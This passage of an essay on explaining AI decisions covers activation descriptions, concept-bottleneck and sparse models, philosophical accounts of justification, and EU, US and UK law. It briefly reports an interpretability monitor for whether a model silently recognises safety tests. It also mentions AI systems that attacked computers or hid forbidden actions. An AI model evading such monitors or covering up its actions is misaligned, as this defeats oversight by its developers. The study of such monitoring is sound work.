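A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8. These scores do not measure how many of the sentences are true. The two copies could develop a private code, in which a false sentence about kings stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

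The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Longer training did not make false claims rarer. Researchers can catch these mistakes by checking the text that the model was reading, but they have no such record for checking descriptions of what the model suspects or intends.

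Researchers can test some of these descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after the words "grab it", the description suggested that it was going to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they made the same kind of edit, changing "reward" to "penalty", and the model gave odd numbers much more often. That result is harder to dismiss because the edit did not name the new answer.

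The tool has also led researchers to a fault in a model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a question in English. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the question could have suggested it. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

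Safety testers also want to use the descriptions to find out whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which is more difficult. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of their descriptions referred to being tested. The method flagged conversations from safety tests more often than real ones, and making the tests more realistic reduced the flags. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. The method evidently detects something related to recognising a test, but no experiment can confirm a flag in a single conversation.

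### How far developers rely on these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team earlier aimed for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey writes in December 2026 that this has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar move by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure their progress.

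Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey mentions cases in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. For investigators trying to learn what led to such an incident, a partial answer next week is more useful than a complete theory in ten years.

A monitor that is sometimes wrong can still be valuable if it catches problems that nothing else would and people look into each alarm. But an applicant whose letter a language model rejected could not tell the true sentences in a description from the invented ones, and neither the engineers nor the bank could fully check it for them.

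### A language model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Guide Labs, argues that language models are hard to interpret because standard training rewards only good predictions, and nothing in it makes their activations divide into units that people understand. The company therefore trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its predictions through a layer of named concepts.

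The layer sits between the main network and the final calculation of scores, and resembles the concept bottlenecks in image models. It represents the final activations as a sum of concepts, each with its own direction, plus a remainder. Because the calculation of scores is just multiplication and addition, the score of every token splits in the same way:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

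Here φ₁(y) is the contribution of the first concept to the score of token y, and ρ(y) is the contribution of everything without a name. No approximation is involved. Suppose a bank's model is writing "We have decided to … your application", and the scores of two possible words split like this:

| | "approve" | "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Formal letters | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Regretful tone | −0.5 | 1.0 |
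| Unnamed remainder | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **3.0** | **6.0** |

Language models turn a difference in scores into odds by raising e to the power of that difference. A lead of 3 makes "refuse" about 20 times as likely as "approve". If an engineer removed the credit-risk concept, the scores would be 3.5 for "refuse" and 2.5 for "approve", making "refuse" only 2.7 times as likely. The engineer can calculate these odds before making the change, and they will hold for this word. "Formal letters" makes an equally large contribution to both words, so it has no effect on the choice between them. An accurate list of the biggest contributions to "refuse" alone would therefore be misleading.

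Steerling-8B also avoids the problem of finding a stand-in for missing words. It was trained to fill in words hidden behind a mask, so the mask is a normal input for it, and replacing a word with the mask gives a fairer measure of how much that word mattered. For any output, the model can also retrieve the training passages that it represents most similarly, though Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused the output.

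### The cost of the concept layer

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Guide Labs calculates that the same design would take up less than 1% of a model as large as today's leading ones. It matters more whether forcing predictions through concepts makes a model worse. The company trained models of two types, with and without the layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. Models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with the amount of computation.

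Larger models also predicted the concepts in a text more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. If this trend continues, readable language models will get easier to understand as they grow, contrary to what many people expect. The trend covers a wide range of model sizes, but the biggest commercial models are well above that range.

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with openly available models of similar size. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of theirs, though they had used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. The model performs respectably, but the comparison is poor evidence of how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Training the same model with and without the layer measures that reduction more directly.

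### Who checks the names

A contribution of 2.5 from "credit risk" is informative only if the name fits. Guide Labs needed far more concepts than people could write by hand, so it generated them mostly with language models:

1. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages of text, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning, and about 17,000 of these failed a test of coherence.
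3. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged those that meant nearly the same thing.
4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new passages, and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

The result is a list of 33,732 labels. Almost all are about content, but some 80 describe tone and 38 refer to demographic groups.

Another language model did most of the checking, rating how well tags and concepts fitted their passages on a scale from 1 to 5. Guide Labs counted a rating of 2 or higher as a success. By that generous standard, 98% of the concepts assigned through the original tags passed. The labels that the smaller model assigned to new passages were less accurate, with an average rating of 2.94 compared with 3.50.

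Guide Labs also ran a study with people, because one language model might give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster and another might approve it. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, seeing the words most characteristic of each concept's passages but not its name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, were borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In a second round with 34 concepts, annotators who didn't know where the names came from rated the generated names about as highly as names other people had written.

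So the names are probably about as good as people would have chosen, for concepts that make sense. But the study covered only 100 concepts, 0.3% of the list, and compared their names with passages of text, not with the activations inside Steerling-8B. Guide Labs separately measures how well the model's own concepts match their names and reports that the match improves with scale.

### What an exact sum leaves out

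Even a good name for a concept can leave out some of the information the concept carries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Someone could still use the concept's contribution to predict exactly what would happen if it were removed, but a reader would not know that gender was involved. In the bank's letters, "credit risk" could similarly carry information about where applicants live. Training includes a penalty that pushes each concept towards its labelled meaning, which reduces this leakage but does not rule it out.

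The unnamed remainder poses a similar risk. In the example above, it favours "approve" by half a point, so the named concepts explain the preference for "refuse". If it had favoured "refuse" by 3 points and the named concepts had cancelled out, the sum would still have been exact but would have explained none of the preference. Guide Labs penalises a large remainder during training and requires the model to report the remainder's size. A user who sees a large remainder knows that the explanation is incomplete, which someone given SHAP values cannot learn from those values.

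The sum also does not explain why a concept was active. An ordinary network processes the letter before the concept layer and, in effect, determines how strongly "credit risk" applies. An applicant could learn that this concept led to the refusal and which words in the letter mattered, but not how the network got from those words to the concept. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

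A fixed list of concept names also solves only part of the retraining problem. Every version of Steerling-8B would use the same concepts, which would make the versions easier to compare. But two versions could still weight those concepts differently, much as retrained versions of a lender's model can rank salary and bonus differently.

### Models with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and others trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed every part a model did not need for a simple task and examined the rest.

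One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

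This shows how the model gets from the input to the output, which Steerling-8B leaves open. The researchers did not have to name concepts beforehand, but they had to work out what each part does, and they managed this only for simple tasks. Gao and others estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but a sparse model used in that way is again an add-on explanation, and somebody would have to check that it matches the original.

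Neither design yet comes close to the most capable models. Steerling-8B's benchmarks compared it with other small models, and the sparse models are smaller still. A hospital that wants to sort incoming letters by subject might find an 8-billion-parameter model good enough, and could see which named concepts determined where each letter went. For help with its most difficult diagnoses, the best available model will be a black box, and the hospital will have to rely on add-on tools to explain its answers, which the model's own developers don't fully trust.

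## Contesting a decision and answering for it

A patient harmed by a model's wrong diagnosis may want to know how the model reached it, but may also want someone to admit the mistake, put it right and say why the hospital relied on the model. Even a true, informative and useful explanation provides only part of this, so those who assume that such an explanation is what responsible use requires need to argue for that separately.

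### Explaining and justifying

Explaining a decision means saying what produced it, while justifying it means saying why it was right. The bank can fully explain its refusal by showing the applicant its formula, their score of 25 and the threshold of 50.

The explanation doesn't give a reason why a default should lower the score by 25 points, why a ten-year-old default should count as much as one from last month, or why the threshold is 50. To justify the refusal, the bank might show that only 70% of similar applicants repay and that it loses money unless 90% do. The applicant could accept every number in the explanation and still reject that justification, for instance because the bank's figures come from a recession.

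An organization can also justify a decision it cannot explain. If a black-box model rejects a loan applicant whose income would not cover the repayments, the bank can defend the refusal on that ground without knowing which inputs led to the model's output.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people affected by automated decisions are owed justifications, not explanations. They draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. In their example, a man gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection. His motive fully explains the donation but doesn't justify putting other patients at risk when he could have gone to his doctor.

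Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but usually don't. In their view, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney mainly needs normative reasons, such as how urgent the other cases are and how likely the transplant is to succeed. They expect people to supply these reasons through moral argument, and doubt that software could. They also imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this rule would trust it less.

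Babic and colleagues model review on the American appeals court. An appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, and doesn't investigate what actually led the trial judge to the decision. They allow an exception for evidence of a bribe, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a bank's model refuses a black applicant because of race, and the applicant also has debts that would have justified a refusal. The bank can give a good normative reason, but it has still discriminated. To discover this, somebody has to find out what the model used, or at least test whether its decision changes when race or a stand-in for race changes.

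Babic and colleagues accept that a justification may concern the process as well as the outcome. A lottery might be an acceptable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but usually not to allocate organs. Justifying a process also requires some explanation, because nobody can judge a process without knowing something about it.

### Reasons for the person who decides

People who act on a model's advice have to answer for what they do. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that people often can't do so without an explanation of the advice. In their main example, a hiring system recommends that Herbert, a human resources manager, reject April, a black woman. The system's recommendation is due to bias, but an independent body has accredited it and Herbert has good grounds to trust it.

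Herbert knows he is rejecting April, but he cannot know he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an act only if they can know what they are doing under the relevant description. Herbert is therefore not to blame for the discrimination. If the developers could not have foreseen it either, perhaps nobody is to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

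In a second version of the story, Herbert ranks April among the top three candidates, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, and either decision will be arbitrary. He could follow the system only when it agrees with him, but then he would have no reason to use it.

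One answer is that Herbert could follow his own judgment or the system's, whichever has the better record. Baum and colleagues agree where such records exist, but say that the two may be equally good and that it is hard to establish how often anyone has picked the best applicant. Their reply is weaker for lending, where a bank can count defaults, though only among the people it lent to.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on, how much each counted and how they affected one another. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit April. The bribe might count against April directly, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. A counterfactual such as "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her" is true in both cases, so Herbert can't use it to find out whether he agrees with the system.

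Baum and colleagues make a good case that the person who decides needs reasons, but they are less convincing about where to get them. They suggest building a simpler system that imitates the original for similar cases, as LIME does, and taking the reasons from that. But the simpler system might rely on April's grades where the original relies on her postcode. Herbert would then feel better informed while still not knowing that he was discriminating. In the experiments with doctors and with people judging car prices, those who saw explanations still often followed bad advice.

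### Whether the available explanations meet an ethical need

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) reaches the harsher conclusion that the explanations now available have no ethical value. Some outputs can be checked independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, and the biopsy result matters far more than the features that led to the classification. Other outputs, such as "best candidate for the job", have no independent check, so people have to evaluate the considerations behind them. An explanation of these outputs would be valuable if it were accurate.

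Robbins doubts that an add-on explanation can show whether a decision relied on race. A model may use combinations of features that stand in for race but that people have no word for, and an explanation in familiar terms will miss them. He compares such an explanation to an outside committee guessing why a hiring committee chose someone, using only the applications and the result.

The biopsy example is less reassuring than it looks, because doctors will test a mole that the program labels cancerous but probably not one that it labels harmless, and missing a cancer is the worse mistake. An explanation might prompt doctors to look again at a mole labeled harmless.

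Robbins's argument about hidden features also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Robbins draws. A bank can re-enter an application with a different address and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the address mattered, however the model used it. This test will not reveal every stand-in for race, but finding one may be enough to support an applicant's complaint. Robbins also considers only explanations that help a user judge a single output. An engineer who uses LIME to find that a model depends on an accidental cue can fix the model before it harms anyone, which has ethical value even if the explanation was only a rough clue.

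Babic and colleagues reject Robbins's earlier argument that people who already know which considerations are acceptable don't need machine learning. A law school might decide that only college grades and admission-test scores should count, and still need data to find the best way to combine them. With only two inputs, though, it could use a readable model. Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes wherever people need to understand the decision.

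### The double-standard argument

Some philosophers think all these demands are unfair to machines. They argue that people often don't know why they made a decision and invent a reasonable-sounding account afterwards. Because we usually accept such accounts, they say, we should also accept simplified explanations of a machine's decisions. Peters (2022) sets out this argument and then criticises it in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*.

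In an experiment by Johansson and others, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Peters replies that giving a reason changes what people do next. When participants were later shown the same pairs, they tended to choose the face they had been tricked into defending. In another study, people who had unknowingly justified a political opinion opposite to their own still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had given reasons. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires somebody with less, so she has an incentive to make the stated reason her real one from then on.

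An add-on explanation does not change how the model makes decisions. If a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity but its explanation cites age, the explanation will be just as wrong next year unless a person intervenes.

This difference is real, but it concerns future decisions. The participants' reasons were still false explanations of the choices they had actually made, and a rejected candidate gains little if the recruiter starts applying the stated reason to other people. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. A bank could also achieve some of the same effect by promising to honour its explanations. If it told applicants that savings would be enough, it would have to lend to them once they had savings.

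The double-standard argument also overstates how much we trust human reasons. In important matters, courts and public authorities have to give written reasons, keep records and allow appeals, partly because nobody relies on an official's own account of their thinking. Equal treatment would mean applying these requirements to decisions made by machines. There is also a case for stricter requirements for machines, since a faulty model affects customers at every branch of a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects those at only one.

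### What a challenger has to show

A refused loan applicant can accept that the bank was right and ask what to change, which researchers call recourse, or argue that the bank was wrong. An explanation such as "With savings, you would have got the loan" is useful for recourse, but it doesn't help someone who would have repaid the loan without savings to argue that the bank was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what the second response requires. They compare three decisions about the same person:

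- The normatively correct decision matches the facts. The bank lends if the person would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision makes the best use of certain features. The bank lends if p(x), the true probability that someone with features x repays, is above a threshold τ that reflects how much risk the bank accepts.
- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability, calculated from whatever data the bank holds, which may contain errors.

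Someone contesting a decision has a strong case if they can show that the actual decision differs from either of the other two, because the bank has then failed by its own standards.

Add-on explanations support a much weaker claim. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, when she rightly believes it should reduce them. If LIME's straight-line rule fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone similar to her, but it may be exactly right for her.

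Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If the bank approved someone almost identical to the applicant, and the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. An anchor that conflicts with what she considers a sufficient reason for a loan also shows only that the model misjudges some people like her. Most models make some mistakes, so the bank can admit this and still refuse her the loan. Her intuition might also be wrong. A lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, however similar they are otherwise.

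Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision.

The first is an error in the data. If the past default on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting it wins the loan at the first bank but not at the second lender. The SHAP values are identical in both cases, so the applicant has to run the model again to find out whether the correction changes the decision. A lender that disputed the new result would have to question its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people should be able to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs. A counterfactual helps in the same way if it happens to mention the mistaken entry, but the applicant still needs proof from elsewhere that the entry is wrong.

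A second kind of evidence comes from other models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong is at least the smaller of the two shares.

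The split between the models shows that the bank's data and methods don't settle the case, which is a good reason to have a person look at it. It doesn't mean that this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse are right, including the bank's. Only the bank can produce evidence of the split, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to report the split to the applicant.

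The third kind is information that the model never uses. A student whose work a detector flags for cheating can produce early drafts and a version history. A borrower might have a guarantor. This is the strongest evidence because it bears directly on whether the student cheated or the borrower will repay, and no explanation of the model could contain it.

All three hold decision-makers to standards they already accept. An applicant who thinks a bank should never judge people by their postcode is challenging the standard itself, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such disputes aside. Explanations could matter more in those disputes, because the applicant first has to learn that their postcode affected the decision.

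### Explanations from an opponent

The applicant usually has to get that information from the bank, which may prefer not to face a complaint. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022), in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, argue that add-on explanations are unsuitable when the provider and recipient have opposing interests. An engineer explaining a model to repair it has every reason to choose the most accurate method, but a lender explaining a refusal can choose the most convenient of what are often many methods.

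A bank can hide a reason for its decision from an applicant without lying. When LIME shows the loan applicant only two features, narrowing the neighbourhood slightly replaces the recorded default with the applicant's savings. If that default is a clerical error, a bank that wanted to avoid a dispute about its records could use the narrower setting, and the applicant would never learn that there was anything to correct. Both explanations follow from the method, so an outsider who sees only one can't show that the bank did anything wrong.

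An auditor with access to the model could discover this, but could also test the model directly, and so needs the explanation less. Bordt and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to decide what a duty to explain should achieve, and whether another measure would achieve it better.

Their argument is strongest where the law does not specify an explanation method. A legislature could fix the method and its settings, or punish misleading explanations. It could also require the provider to state how far an explanation holds, as explanation cards do. These measures would give a lender less choice, though somebody would still have to check that the lender complied.

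### The GDPR and the Court of Justice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 lets them ask for a person to intervene and contest the decision themselves. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

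In February 2025, the Court explained what Article 15(1)(h) requires in case C-203/22, which Günther and colleagues cite as a source of the duty to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because she could not be expected to understand it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

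The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation has to be faithful. A surrogate that matches the outputs but relies on different features would not describe how the company used the customer's data. A counterfactual that the company has checked by running the model could still qualify, since it is true and comes close to the Court's own suggestion. A list of SHAP values is harder to defend, because the customer can't use it to work out how different data would have changed the decision. The Court did not rule on any particular technique, so this is a matter of interpretation.

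### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that an official or employee makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can demand that the organisation using the system give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

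The date when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply is not entirely clear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general date of application, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay concerns the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, dates that the amendment does not specifically address stay the same.

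On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in one of the delayed sections. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, applicants cannot count on having that right.

Article 86 does not mention fidelity or any method of explanation, but the explanation presumably has to be faithful, because a false account of the main elements of a decision could hardly be meaningful. An add-on could supply only part of the explanation, because the applicant is also entitled to know what role the system played. For example, SHAP values for a credit score don't show whether the loan officer could have overridden the score, or ever does so.

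### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have entitled applicants turned down by American lenders to the specific principal reasons. Under the rule's official commentary, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, though according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

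The commentary suggests two ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The comparison with all applicants resembles SHAP, which extends it to models with interactions.

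When the refused applicant is compared with all applicants, SHAP gives −12.5 each for savings and the default. When the comparison is with the two kinds of applicant who score 50 and 55, it gives −15 for savings and −12.5 for the default. Either way, the bank would list the lack of savings and the past default, and both reasons would be true. But the second lender, whose SHAP values are identical, could send the same notice, although changing only the savings or only the default would not get the applicant a loan there. The American rule requires the lender to give accurate reasons, but not to say what would reverse the decision.

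An add-on can therefore satisfy the rule if it names the factors the model actually used. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complex to explain. It added that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations, which may be impossible for some models. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from guidance.

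### The UK regulator's conditions

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Organisations that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement must tell the people affected about those decisions and let them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. The ICO reports that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

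The regulator's guidance on explaining such decisions is not law, but it deals with add-ons more directly than any of the rules above. The regulator first advises lenders to use fully transparent systems, which the standards of justification for credit decisions "largely dictate". It accepts that a black box may be the most effective choice for tasks such as recognising speech or classifying images, but advises organisations to use one only if supplementary tools make it explainable enough for the field. Those tools have to reduce the risks sufficiently and give people meaningful information about the rationale for any particular result.

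The guidance suggests fidelity as the main goal, meaning a reliable and accurate approximation of the system's behaviour. The surrogate tree that used the side of the river instead of jobs might pass that test, but it would fail the checklist's requirement for an accurate account of the logic behind an output. The ICO doesn't separate the two requirements, so an organisation could meet the easier one and believe it had met both.

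Unlike the Court of Justice, the regulator openly accepts approximations, but it expects organisations to tell their staff and the people affected that the tools do not give a full picture of the model. An applicant who is told this knows that the stated reason for a refusal may be incomplete, and has grounds to ask for a person to review the case.

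## Responsible use without an explanation

Laws on automated decisions generally give people a right to some account of how a decision was made. Some philosophers think doctors can responsibly rely on a program without such an account, as long as thorough testing has shown that it works. Computer scientists have proposed ways to control a black box from outside, by checking its inputs and outputs, using a readable model to reach the conclusion, or keeping a record for investigators.

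### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for testing in 2019, with an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works before anybody knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they thought this made a recurrence less likely, until trials proved them wrong.
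3. Where people understand causes this poorly, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation.
4. Less accurate programs miss more diseases and lead to more unnecessary tests.
5. Hospitals should therefore not prefer a readable program to a more accurate black box, unless they have evidence that its other benefits outweigh this harm.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but still wants safeguards for black boxes. Regulators would allow each program only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied places and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

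The failures of medical theory don't make it less useful to know what a model relies on. They are a good reason to test treatments, and a strong reply to anyone who wants a theory of a disease before using a program that detects it, but an explanation of a model is not a theory of a disease. Even if doctors are as mistaken about a disease as the surgeons were about cancer, a hospital that finds out its program relies on patients' ages has learned something true about the program.

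London also discusses the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of dying, and concludes that a model should be validated for the exact decision it will inform. That is sound advice, but a trial that sent asthma patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers found the danger by reading a rule, which put no one at risk.

An accurate program also saves lives only if doctors act on its advice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, defends readable systems partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes.

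### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the case for testing into computational reliabilism, a theory of when people are justified in believing a program's output.

Their first premise is that explanation tools cannot make a black box trustworthy. A heatmap comes from a second program, and a doctor needs some reason to believe that this program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is also too complicated to follow, the doctor is no better off. This is a fair objection to heatmaps and surrogates. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it, and it doesn't apply to a short list of rules, which needs no second program.

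The next premise is that people are justified in believing the results of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even if nobody can follow the calculation. But "most of the time" is an average. Suppose 4% of patients have kidney disease and the program gives all of them the wrong dose. It could still be right for 96% of patients, and a doctor who knew only that figure would trust the doses for patients with kidney disease too.

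The theory therefore depends on the evidence for reliability, and Durán and Jongsma adopt four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
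- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency to their list of indicators, and at one point call it necessary. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's main claim that trust does not require transparency. Their *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) restates that nobody has to look inside the algorithm, and adds that the list is open-ended and has no fixed order of importance. This makes the theory flexible, but it leaves a hospital without a way to tell when it has enough evidence.

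Véliz and colleagues also note that a program can stop being reliable. In their example, people in one postcode get severe cancers because of a toxic factory, and a program learns to treat the postcode as a warning sign. If the factory closes five years later, the program may keep sending people from there for unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to detect because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. Aspirin is a poor comparison here because its mechanism stays the same, while many programs change as they receive new data.

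Under the last part of the theory, being justified in believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the program's result does not settle which of them is right. Véliz and colleagues reply that the line between believing and acting is less clear when a program recommends treatments. Such a program may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find them in a black box.

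### The word "portable"

The chest X-ray network that responded to the word "portable" is a hard case for this theory, because it can be right for a bad reason. In a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, the radiology researcher John Zech describes heatmaps of a network trained on scans from the US National Institutes of Health. In one heatmap, the suspicious patch in the lung counted against pneumonia, while the word "portable", the scanner's markers and the edges of the picture counted for it. The network still gave this scan a higher risk than 88% of the others.

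The word does predict disease, because technicians bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to leave their beds. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how ill the patient is and wants to know what is in the lungs.

Rudin writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even with an explained one. In fact, an add-on explanation is what drew attention to it. The evidence is also weaker than Rudin's account suggests. It consists of heatmaps for a handful of scans, and the NIH data do not record which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how much the network relied on that. In the published study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues mention only that a network "could potentially" learn this shortcut.

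Suppose a network did learn it. The usual checks would differ a great deal in whether they caught the problem:

| Check | Would it reveal the shortcut? |
|---|---|
| New scans from the same hospital | No, because the word predicts disease there too |
| Scans from other hospitals | Perhaps not, because doctors elsewhere also order portable scans for very ill patients |
| Separate scores for portable and ordinary scans | Probably, if somebody recorded which were which |
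| Covering the word and running the network again | Yes, but not if the network also recognises the machine in other ways |

Testing at other hospitals works much better for shortcuts that are specific to one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network on scans from the NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. On new scans from the same two places, the network scored 0.931 on the ranking measure, where 0.5 is guesswork. On scans from Indiana it scored 0.815. Part of the higher score came from recognising the hospital, since ranking the scans only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

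The researchers confirmed this by changing the training data. When pneumonia was equally common in the scans from both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on new scans from the original hospitals (0.739). When they made pneumonia 99 times as common in the Mount Sinai scans, the score rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A hospital that considered only the scores from the original hospitals would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

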